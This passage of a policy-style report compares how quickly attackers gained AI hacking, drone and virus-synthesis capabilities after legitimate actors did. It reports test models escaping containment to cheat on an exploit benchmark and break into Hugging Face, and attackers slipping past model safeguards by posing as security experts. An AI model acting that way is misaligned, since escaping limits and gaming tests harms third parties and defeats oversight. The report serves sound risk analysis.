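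Both arguments are about rediscovery, but EternalBlue was stolen, and Coruna's spread seems to have involved theft or resale. Even if the RAND rate is exactly right, it could badly understate the danger of keeping an exploit, because a thief doesn't need to find the flaw. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to consider the chance of losing the exploit, possibly without knowing it, as well as the chance of rediscovery.

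To the American public, the NSA was a legitimate actor, and it reached this exact capability before the attackers, who used the NSA's own code. But defenders get no warning from a secret lead until the agency tells someone who can fix the flaw. If the NSA had told Microsoft a year earlier, and Microsoft had patched the flaw just as quickly, Windows users would have had 14 months to install the patch before WannaCry instead of two. The NSA would have lost a year of intelligence from EternalBlue, or at least from the computers whose owners installed the patch.

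Outsiders can't tell whether the original owner of the Coruna hacking kit tried to warn anyone about the flaws it exploited. In January 2024, Apple patched one of the main ones without crediting an outside researcher, and no government seems to have admitted ever owning the kit.

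## AI that finds and exploits software flaws, 2024 to 2026

The thieves who used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency relied on experts who had probably spent millions of dollars building it. Since 2024, AI has done a growing share of this kind of work, but the work requires several skills, which AI systems acquired at different times.

Finding an unknown flaw means noticing a mistake that a program's makers missed. Building an exploit for it is often harder, because many flaws let an attacker crash a program but not control it. Running an intrusion means moving through somebody's network, choosing what to try next and leaving with something valuable. People tend to call all three "AI hacking", which makes it easy to compare a laboratory's success at one with a criminal's success at another.

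### What developers and researchers could do

In October 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. The maintainers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, and Google announced the find on 1 November. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had found an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Older automated tools had been finding flaws for decades but had missed this one. By August 2025, Google had listed 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

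That month, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task. The teams agreed to release their systems as open source, which made them available to both defenders and attackers.

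Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In a test on flaws in Firefox, Mythos built a working exploit 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Developers didn't need a specialised hacking system to get such results. General-purpose models can excel at finding flaws, as deSouza (2026) pointed out that month in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*.

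Mythos could also run an intrusion. It was the first model to complete the whole attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, and did so in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public because it was worried about misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model. This put the adaptation buffer into practice from the day Anthropic disclosed the capability. But the buffer is only useful once people have written and installed patches, and at launch more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched.

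People had become the bottleneck. In another 2026 project, Google's agents found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Consultants had to reproduce each flaw by hand before Google counted it.

### Attacks that people still directed

Criminals were using AI inside victims' networks well before anyone caught them using it to build a zero-day exploit. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first cases the group had seen of attackers deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running.

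Anthropic reported a more ambitious attack the same month. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The AI sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

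The campaign doesn't count as a first harmful use because a hostile state ran it. But the state had no obvious lead over criminals here. The extortionist's case came to light about three months earlier, and both attackers used a product that Anthropic sold to the public.

By September 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Stealing passwords in bulk is an old crime, so the case is evidence that AI helps criminals work faster and with fewer people, not that it gives them a new capability. It also suggests that RAND's scale of attackers, which is based partly on staff and time, may now underrate small groups.

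### A modest zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes well-known criminals working together on a plan to attack many organisations at once. Their exploit targeted a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began. Since the exploit was ready for use, the first harmful use dates from May 2026 at the latest.

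The exploit was much less impressive than anything Anthropic had shown in April. It bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google, as quoted by The Next Web, said the group already had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". Criminals with that record might have found such a flaw without AI, so the case is weak evidence that AI lets amateurs find zero-days.

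Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals find the flaw and exploit it. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the AI had apparently invented. These details are good evidence that AI wrote much of the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google also argued that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption by the developer, a kind of error that language models are good at detecting and older tools usually miss.

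A more careful criminal could have deleted the explanations and the fake score, and then investigators might never have suspected AI. There could easily have been earlier cases that nobody recognised.

Google didn't name the model the criminals had used, but it didn't think it was its own Gemini. If the model was on general sale, keeping Mythos from the public would have made no difference in this case.

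### An attack that nobody directed

On 16 November, Google announced that its researchers had found a system that they named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system monitored new patches to widely used software, identified the flaw each patch repaired, then wrote and used an exploit without a person approving each step. Victims' data on the same server suggested that the operator was mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

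Someone chose to build the "fully automated" system and set it running. It attacked flaws that vendors had already fixed, so websites whose owners installed patches quickly were at much less risk. According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. It said that autonomous tools often left recognisable traces and that some AI-written exploits failed.

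Nobody has publicly established who ran it. The code had comments in Russian, but Google named neither a group nor a state. If the operator was a criminal, the first harmful use of this capability came no later than November 2026. If it was a hostile state, there may be no known use by a low-resource attacker yet, and the lag is still growing.

Besides Exploit_agent, attackers used two open-source AI hacking frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Google Threat Intelligence Group had warned about attackers using such frameworks in October, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). The frameworks are meant to help security testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and, as with Claude Code, the attackers could start from a finished product.

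### How patches help attackers

An expert can often work out what flaw a patch repaired by comparing the program before and after, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In May 2008, the computer scientist David Brumley and three colleagues showed that software could do much of this automatically. They generated exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs, in some cases within minutes. They warned that anyone who received a patch early could attack people still waiting for it.

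More than 18 years passed between that paper and the announcement of exploit_agent. The delay is probably weak evidence of how hard the method was to copy. Skilled attackers could already do the comparison by hand, and unskilled ones could wait for somebody to publish an exploit. Neither had much reason to hurry, because many organisations took months to install patches. The 2008 techniques also didn't work on every program, and attackers usually need more than an input that triggers a flaw to break into a system. General-purpose AI models made automation much more flexible, since they can read unfamiliar code, write an exploit and try again when it fails.

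In early 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and that five more groups joined in within a week. By comparison, Windows users had 59 days between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack. Two cases can't establish a trend, and some attackers moved within days long before AI could help them. But four days is too short for an organisation that tests patches before installing them.

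In the BeyondTrust case, Hacktron, a legitimate actor, found the flaw first, and attackers may have benefited from its discovery. The vendor had to tell its customers about the flaw, which also revealed it to everyone else. Staying silent would have left customers exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently. AI that finds flaws for defenders therefore also gives attackers more flaws to exploit, unless customers can install the patches in time.

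Software companies and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google found that half of the flaws it thought AI had discovered let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's computer, compared with 26% of the others. It thought this was largely because researchers point their agents at important systems. But Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026.

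Faster exploit development doesn't always produce more working attacks. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI, but defenders still had to spend time identifying the ones that worked.

### When a developer's own models broke in

In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while their developer was testing them. OpenAI (2026) was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The test, ExploitGym, took place in a sealed environment, but the models tried to cheat by looking for the answers elsewhere. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then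 broke into Hugging Face on the guess that it might have the answers.

The models began escaping on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found that an AI system had run the whole intrusion. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and it told Hugging Face whose system was responsible the next day.

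*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that gave it a chance to stop the escape. In late May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call let the test continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the escape.

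OpenAI's demonstration of this capability was also an attack on Hugging Face, which had no warning. This challenges the usual argument's assumption that a legitimate actor can reach a dangerous capability without hurting anyone. The breach isn't a first harmful use under the rule for dating cases, because OpenAI meant no harm and still counts as a legitimate actor. But a lead benefits the public much less if the leader can't contain what it's testing. The lapse doesn't seem to have been unique, since Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, according to The Record.

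The breach was a better warning to other organisations than a laboratory test such as The Last Ones, which had no defenders, because Hugging Face had a security team that detected and stopped the intrusion. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the team did much of its analysis with AI, including a Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. OpenAI said that organisations should treat deliberate attacks by similar groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

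A small gang may still have been unable to carry out a breach like this at the time. The prototype wasn't on sale, customers of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to get past its safeguards, and the models used a substantial amount of computing power just to find a way out.

### How long the lags were

The table pairs each demonstration with the closest known use by an attacker. It uses the dates Google announced the attacks, because the dates the attackers first had the capability aren't public.

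| Capability | Legitimate actor's demonstration | Attacker's use | Lag | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw | Big Sleep, October 2024 | Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | 19 months | 18 months |
| Building an exploit for an unknown flaw | Mythos, April 2026 | Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Running an intrusion in a simulated network | Mythos, April 2026 | Exploit_agent, November 2026 | 7 months | 7 months |
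| Running an intrusion in a real network | OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Exploit_agent, November 2026 | 4 months | Just under 4 months |
| Building exploits from patches automatically | Brumley and colleagues, May 2008 | Exploit_agent, November 2026 | 18.5 years | 18.5 years |

All of the lags are positive, but the true lags could be shorter or longer. The attackers must have had their tools before Google wrote about them, which would make the lags shorter. The developers may have had these capabilities before they announced them, which would make the lags longer. For example, Anthropic's previous model had already built two Firefox exploits, so April 2026 is somewhat late as the date for building exploits. The last three rows assume that exploit_agent belonged to a low-resource attacker.

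Google caught the criminals behind the exploit 19 months after it announced Big Sleep and about a month after Mythos. Big Sleep left more time to prepare, but a single flaw in a database program was hardly a reason for a hospital to reorganise how it installs patches. Mythos was a much more persuasive warning. People may often have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that leaves them little time.

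The one-month figure also understates how far behind the criminals were. Mythos could combine several flaws to escape a browser's protections, while the criminals had a way past the second step of a login. There seems to be no public case of a low-resource attacker building exploits as good as Mythos's by early December 2026. If that is the relevant capability, the lag would be at least eight months and still growing.

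### Attackers who use the developers' own products

These lags are much shorter than the years that a crime syndicate would wait to afford its own frontier model, mainly because attackers use the developers' models instead. Their lag is then roughly

lag = time until release + time to get past the safeguards + time to prepare the attack

The attacker's budget has little effect on the lag in this formula. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months, and attackers then need two weeks to get around its safeguards and two more to prepare, the lag is about seven months for a syndicate or a lone hacker. Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025 and that August reported its use in the extortion of 17 organisations, so the release, the evasion and the attack all happened within about six months.

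Attackers can often get past an AI model's safeguards with little more than a lie. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a group linked to China tell Gemini to act as a security expert examining router software. A spy's request like this can look almost identical to one from someone who protects routers for a living. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

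To get access to AI models, some attackers also use software that registers accounts automatically and moves from one free trial to the next. Others steal accounts, and the black-market price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Matthews reports that criminals have hijacked companies' cloud accounts to run AI, leaving some companies with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and, in the worst cases, a total of $1 million. Because the victims pay for the computing power, these hijackings weaken the argument that attackers with few resources can't afford to run the best models for long.

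The higher prices are also a sign that the developers' controls have some effect, since nobody would pay much for a stolen account if a legitimate one worked just as well. Google and Anthropic close accounts that attackers misuse, but closures might not have stopped exploit_agent, which combined frontier models with locally hosted ones.

Holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, lengthens the first term of the formula for everyone without access. This stops helping once another company sells or gives away an equally capable model.

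### Twenty-two zero-days in a month

If AI is helping attackers find many new flaws, the number of exploited zero-days should rise. Google counted an average of 8 a month in 2025, 11 a month in 2026 and 22 in August 2026.

The published accounts differ on whether the figure of 11 a month includes August. Otto contrasts August with 11 a month "earlier in 2026", while Markovic gives 11 as the average for 2026, from data through the end of August. If August is included, attackers exploited about 88 zero-days in eight months, and the first seven months averaged 9.4. August alone would then account for more than half of the increase over 2025.

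August's high count could be a one-off, though probably not one due to chance alone. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years. They don't turn up independently, though, because one break-in may use several flaws and a single busy group can raise the count on its own.

Better detection could also explain part of the rise, because defenders use AI too, as Hugging Face did to detect and reconstruct the July intrusion. Twice as many flaws now become known each month, so investigators also have more chances to find evidence in old records that attackers used a flaw before the patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its zero-day figures can change as people discover past incidents, so the August count may not be final.

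The figures for flaws that already had patches are better evidence that attackers changed their behaviour. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026, including zero-days. Without the zero-days, the averages are about 2.5 and 7, so the number of exploited flaws with patches nearly tripled while zero-days rose by less than 40%. Better detection seems a weaker explanation for this increase, because defenders already know what to look for once a flaw is public.

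The exploited flaws also became more serious. In all of 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75. The monthly rate rose fourfold, compared with 1.7-fold for exploited flaws overall. Better detection alone would be more likely to add obscure attacks to the count, since attacks on high-risk flaws tend to be the easiest to notice.

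Even so, these figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI. Google called it only "possible" that attackers found it easier to use AI on patches and published exploits than to discover new zero-days. It described the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend. Given exploit_agent and the rise in attacks on patched flaws, AI has probably helped attackers exploit such flaws faster. The evidence that it has given them many more zero-days is much weaker, consisting mainly of one modest exploit in May and one unusual month.

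## Drones: cheap parts and armed groups

Armed groups started from drones that anyone could buy online, just as criminals start from AI products that companies sell to the public. States had long used armed drones against these groups, which *Reaping the Whirlwind* (Plaw and Santoro, 2017) described as "turning the tables". In early 2017, the Islamic State was using small camera drones to bomb soldiers in Iraq and Syria. Companies had developed the consumer quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, mainly for photography, and no army seems to have made it a routine weapon before the Islamic State did.

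As with the IRA's parking timers, who came first depends on what counts as the capability. Genest (2019) notes in *The Exploration of Terrorist's Use of Unmanned Aerial System* that terrorists didn't create recreational drones, but considers weaponizing them a form of innovation.

### From filming to bombing

In *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (2016), Don Rassler, who studies terrorism at West Point, the US Army's academy, dates the first sign of the programme to June 2013, when Iraqi authorities arrested five men. They accused the men of planning to spread sarin and mustard gas from remote-controlled helicopters, though nobody independently verified the accusation.

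The evidence improves in August 2014, when the group posted a video of a Syrian air base that it had filmed with a DJI Phantom, a popular consumer quadcopter. It had scouted the base from the air before sending in suicide bombers. In April 2015, it used a drone to help direct artillery during an attack on an oil refinery in Baiji, Iraq.

By 2015, Islamic State was already considering using drones to carry explosives. Internal documents that Iraqi forces recovered in Mosul, later obtained by Rassler's institute, the Combating Terrorism Center, included mission forms that drone operators filled out that year, with checkboxes for "bombing" and "explosive plane". In December 2015, Kurdish fighters reported that an Islamic State drone carrying explosives had blown up, but this was never confirmed.

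The first confirmed deaths from an Islamic State drone came in October 2016, when a bomb disguised as a battery exploded while Kurdish fighters were inspecting a drone they had shot down. It killed two of them and seriously injured two French soldiers. In January 2017, Islamic State released a video of nearly a dozen attacks in which quadcopters dropped small bombs with fair accuracy.

By that spring, the Islamic State was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a day early that year when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. At one point, 12 were overhead. American and allied jets controlled the sky above the drones, but the troops below could only shoot at them with small arms.

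The bombs killed few people, with military officials putting the total at more than a dozen. Rassler writes that they injured dozens more, though a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was treating at least ten victims a day, which would reach dozens within a week. The drones did more to frighten and delay soldiers than to kill them. They also guided suicide drivers through the streets and helped crews aim mortars and rockets, but the officials' total probably doesn't include any deaths from those attacks.

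### Supply and decline

The Islamic State bought drones and related equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One supply network belonged to two Bangladeshi brothers, who used technology companies in the UK, Bangladesh and Spain as cover. On 24 March 2015, one of them, Siful Sujan, placed 12 orders with a single company for the same batch of drone parts. The orders totalled more than $16,000, and the parts were to go to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State controlled.

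Those purchases appear to have been legal. Investigators believe the early ones were for a project to counter American drones, not for bombing. After a drone strike killed Sujan in December 2015, the network seems to have focused more on buying drones the group could turn into weapons.

Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found out how the group had acquired nine drones recovered in the field. Seven came from different sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Someone bought one through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in the UK, and investigators found it in Iraq soon afterwards.

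A bright teenager could have done the conversion, but bombing on this scale took far greater resources. The Islamic State controlled cities, factories and stocks of explosives, and it tried to run its drone programme with standard forms and central management. Like Aum Shinrikyo, it was close to the upper limit of what this report counts as a low-resource attacker.

Reported sightings of Islamic State drones fell to only seven in September 2017. Over the summer, American aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for supplying and arming the drones. DJI had also programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, though a skilled user could probably get around the restriction. But the group was losing territory at the same time. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) attributes the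 high number of attacks in 2017 almost entirely to the group's defence of Mosul and Raqqa, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline was due to measures against drones and how much to the loss of those cities.

### Who was first?

The Islamic State wasn't the first group to drop explosives from a small drone. A video that appeared in August 2016 reportedly showed Hezbollah, which Iran supports, dropping two bomblets from a modified commercial drone in Syria. Jund al-Aqsa, a Syrian militant group, dropped explosives from one in September.

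Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine may have been even earlier. According to Hammes, they used small drones to drop incendiary grenades on four Ukrainian ammunition depots between 2015 and 2017, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. These attacks did far more material damage than the Islamic State's bombs, but attacks on four depots in about three years don't amount to routine use.

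Some lawful users were earlier too. In 1943, the United States flew the BQ-2, a pilotless aircraft designed to crash into a target with a 2,000-pound warhead, but decided it was too expensive. In December 2008, an American hobbyist, Jim Simmons, fired a handgun from a remote-controlled helicopter. Simmons wasn't working for a company or a government, but he meant no harm.

The table compares lawful users with groups that had no state sponsor.

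| Capability | Lawful user | Armed group | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone built to carry a bomb | United States, 1943 | Jund al-Aqsa, 2016 | 73 years |
| Arming a hobby aircraft | American hobbyist, 2008 | Jund al-Aqsa, 2016 | About 8 years |
| Dropping bombs from a consumer drone | Iraqi forces, April 2017 | Jund al-Aqsa, September 2016 | −7 months |
| Using consumer drones as weapons on a large scale | Ukraine, 2022 | Islamic State, early 2017 | About −5 years |

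The Iraqi forces in the third row copied the tactic from the Islamic State while fighting the group in Mosul. The date in the last row comes from BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*, which identifies the war in Ukraine as the first large-scale military use of commercial drones.

Armed groups therefore seem to have been the first to make a cheap consumer drone a routine weapon. An army may have tested the idea earlier in secret, but a test is much less than a campaign of 60 attacks a month. A different armed group could still have been first, since Rassler left out several Syrian and Libyan rebel groups, including one that had used a drone loaded with explosives.

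### Fifteen years of warnings

People worried about terrorists using drones long before 2017. In 1993, Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter for spreading sarin. By October 2002, Louis Mizell, a former US intelligence officer, had listed 43 cases in which terrorist groups had threatened, developed or used remote-controlled delivery systems. In 2003, Hamas supporters were discussing online how to load model aircraft with explosives, and complaining about how little the aircraft could carry.

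In 2002, Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service told a US Senate committee that drones would appeal to terrorists because they were cheap, accurate and likely to get past air defences. But in 2008, Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND compared drones with guns and ordinary bombs, found that drones had no major advantage against similar targets, and called them a "niche threat".

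RAND's study was about attacks on the United States, so the events in Mosul are a poor test of its judgement. As of July 2018, nobody linked to or inspired by the Islamic State had used a drone as a weapon anywhere in the West. Many of the early warnings were also about poison gas or assassinations, and would have given an infantry officer little reason to prepare for grenades.

Sales of consumer drones were a poor warning of armed use for a similar reason. They showed that anyone could buy a drone with a camera, but not which buyers would attach a bomb to one, or when.

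The best warning came from the Islamic State itself. Its air base video appeared 26 months before its first confirmed drone killings, and the unconfirmed Kurdish report of an explosive drone came ten months before the killings. The US military was clearly paying attention. In March 2015, it struck a vehicle carrying fighters who had just flown a drone, and by October 2016, it had carried out at least eight more strikes to destroy drones.

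Rassler's first report came out that same month. He judged an attack with a single drone moderately likely but not very deadly, and warned that the danger lay in the number of drones and the group's ingenuity. The forecast was good, but it came only a few months before the peak. The people who had to respond knew about the drones but couldn't get defences to the troops in time.

### Why armies were slow

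There is little direct evidence about why rich armies didn't adopt consumer drones sooner. The simplest explanation is that they had better alternatives. An American commander who wanted to bomb a vehicle in Mosul could call in a jet or a large military drone. The Islamic State had no air force, so even a drone that dropped one grenade was a big improvement.

Armies can adopt cheap drones quickly when they need them, which fits this explanation. Iraqi forces copied the tactic within months, and in Ukraine, according to BISI, commercial drones helped narrow the gap between the two sides' air forces.

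Armies also expect more of a weapon, so a drone that failed an army's tests could still be useful to the Islamic State. The group's drones were easy to jam or take over if soldiers noticed them coming, which gives an army that expects to fight an enemy with good jammers a reason to reject them. The group also made its bombs from whatever materials it had, while an army has to consider the safety of the soldiers who would carry them.

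Procurement rules probably added to the delay. An army usually has to specify what it wants, test it and sign a contract, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the model. Hammes argues that the anarchists who developed small dynamite bombs benefited from having no bureaucracy or risk analysis to slow them down. Armed groups that use drones may have the same advantage, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the armies' delay came from procurement rules and how much from a lack of need.

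Even armies that had no use for cheap drones needed protection from them, so slow adoption doesn't explain slow defence. Existing air defences were built for larger targets. In 2014, Israel shot down two Hamas drones with Patriot missiles, its first Patriot interceptions in combat since the 1991 Gulf War. An Israeli air force officer compared the drones to model aeroplanes. The following year, Egyptian border troops reportedly saw three Hamas drones on radar but couldn't hit them because they were flying at 750 metres, too high for small arms.

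Defences designed for small drones have weaknesses too. A soldier with a handheld jammer has to notice the drone first, and some residents of Mosul said they could neither see nor hear the drones above them. Automatic systems protect only the places where someone has installed them, so attackers can strike elsewhere.

By September 2017, the Pentagon had started a $700 million emergency programme to find better defences, but the worst of the bombing was already over. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* calls these the first recorded American deaths from an enemy drone and attributes the attack to Kataib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia.

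### From Ukraine back to armed groups

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian and Ukrainian armies did much more with small drones than the Islamic State had. They dropped grenades from consumer models and crashed first-person-view (FPV) drones, steered through an onboard camera, into soldiers and vehicles. States were now developing tactics that armed groups could learn.

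Armed groups learned some drone skills directly from specialists. In September 2026, CNN reported that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, according to allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026). Two of the Ukrainians said they trained fighters and helped run operations but didn't fight on the front line. A Ukrainian operator said Ukrainians had helped the rebels take the town of Kidal.

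*African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos released by the FLA separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate of their FPV drones attacking Russian forces in Mali. The FLA was already using FPV drones by October 2025, when *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) included a still from one of its videos. An army used this newer weapon first, and an armed group followed less than four years later.

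The Ukrainians in Mali are teaching armed groups, as Hezbollah once taught al-Qaeda. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch are also working with the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, to develop their own drones. In Myanmar, armed groups seem to have relied more on one another. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones there to commercial parts, freely available information, informal networks for sharing knowledge and improvised production.

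In Latin America, drones spread to groups motivated by money. In October 2017, Mexican authorities caught four men with a bomb-carrying drone in an area that several drug gangs were fighting over. Colombia's armed groups started later but caught up quickly. ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures for the same years were 0, 61 and 333.

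African insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, and the FLA and JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, were responsible for more than half. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) links JNIM alone to more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years. The two figures probably count different things, unless JNIM carried out an unusually large number of attacks in early 2026.

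### How many groups use armed drones?

Published counts of armed groups with drones range from 18 to 469, mostly because they measure different things. *A Flying Reign of Terror?* (Haugstvedt, 2023) identified 18 militant actors that researchers could link to more than five drone attacks each between 2013 and 2023. *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024) counted more than 65 groups known to possess drones, whether or not they had attacked anyone. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counted 469 groups, including gangs and militias, that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years.

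The figure of 18 is the best guide to how many groups had made drones a regular weapon by early 2023, and the figure of 469 is the best guide to how many had tried them by late 2025. Of the 469, 58 first attacked with drones in 2025. If the other 411 all started in the previous four years, that was about 100 a year, so the number of new users each year may have begun to fall even as attacks in places like Colombia rose sharply.

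Haugstvedt's later study counted attacks instead of groups, and found 1,122 from 2006 to 2023. The real number is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only 257 attacks by the Islamic State, which could have carried out that many in three or four months at its peak. The attacks killed at least 494 people, but 200 of them died in two attacks that also involved missiles. About half the attacks reached their targets.

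Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of the attacks, and the Houthis alone carried out 431. These groups often use larger, military-style drones and have a state's help, so their attacks are weak evidence about what cheap parts make possible. Excluding these groups leaves about 517 attacks, and the Islamic State carried out half of those.

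## Synthetic biology: published experiments and attempted attacks

Biologists can order DNA online, much as armed groups ordered drone parts. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. Since 2002, scientists have used such DNA to build several viruses, including some that can kill people. No low-resource attacker is known to have done the same, so legitimate actors still lead in this field. It's less clear why that lead has lasted or whether anyone has made good use of it.

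### Poliovirus and the 1918 flu

In July 2002, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made live poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. The work took about three years. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the result didn't surprise specialists, because researchers had shown in 1981 that a DNA copy of the poliovirus genome could produce infectious virus. But unlike the 1981 team, the 2002 team didn't need real poliovirus to start with. Eckard Wimmer, a member of the 2002 team, told the *New York Times* that they meant the study as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

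In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people and since disappeared from nature. They took its sequence from preserved tissue, including, as *Principles of synthetic biology* notes, lung samples that had stayed frozen. Reading the genome took about ten years, and a single scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then did the work with the live virus. The US government added the reconstructed virus to its list of controlled pathogens in the same month as the announcement, but the listing only restricts people who obey the law or fear inspectors.

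### Horsepox

Poxviruses are much larger than poliovirus, and the one that causes smallpox is among the most feared pathogens. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, and the only known stocks of the virus are in Russia and the United States.

On 2 March 2017, the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox, a related virus thought to be extinct. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) describes how scientists at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox with modest funding from Tonix, using the sequence of a virus from a Mongolian horse that fell ill in 1976. Two people did the experiments, and a headline in *Science* gave the cost as $100,000.

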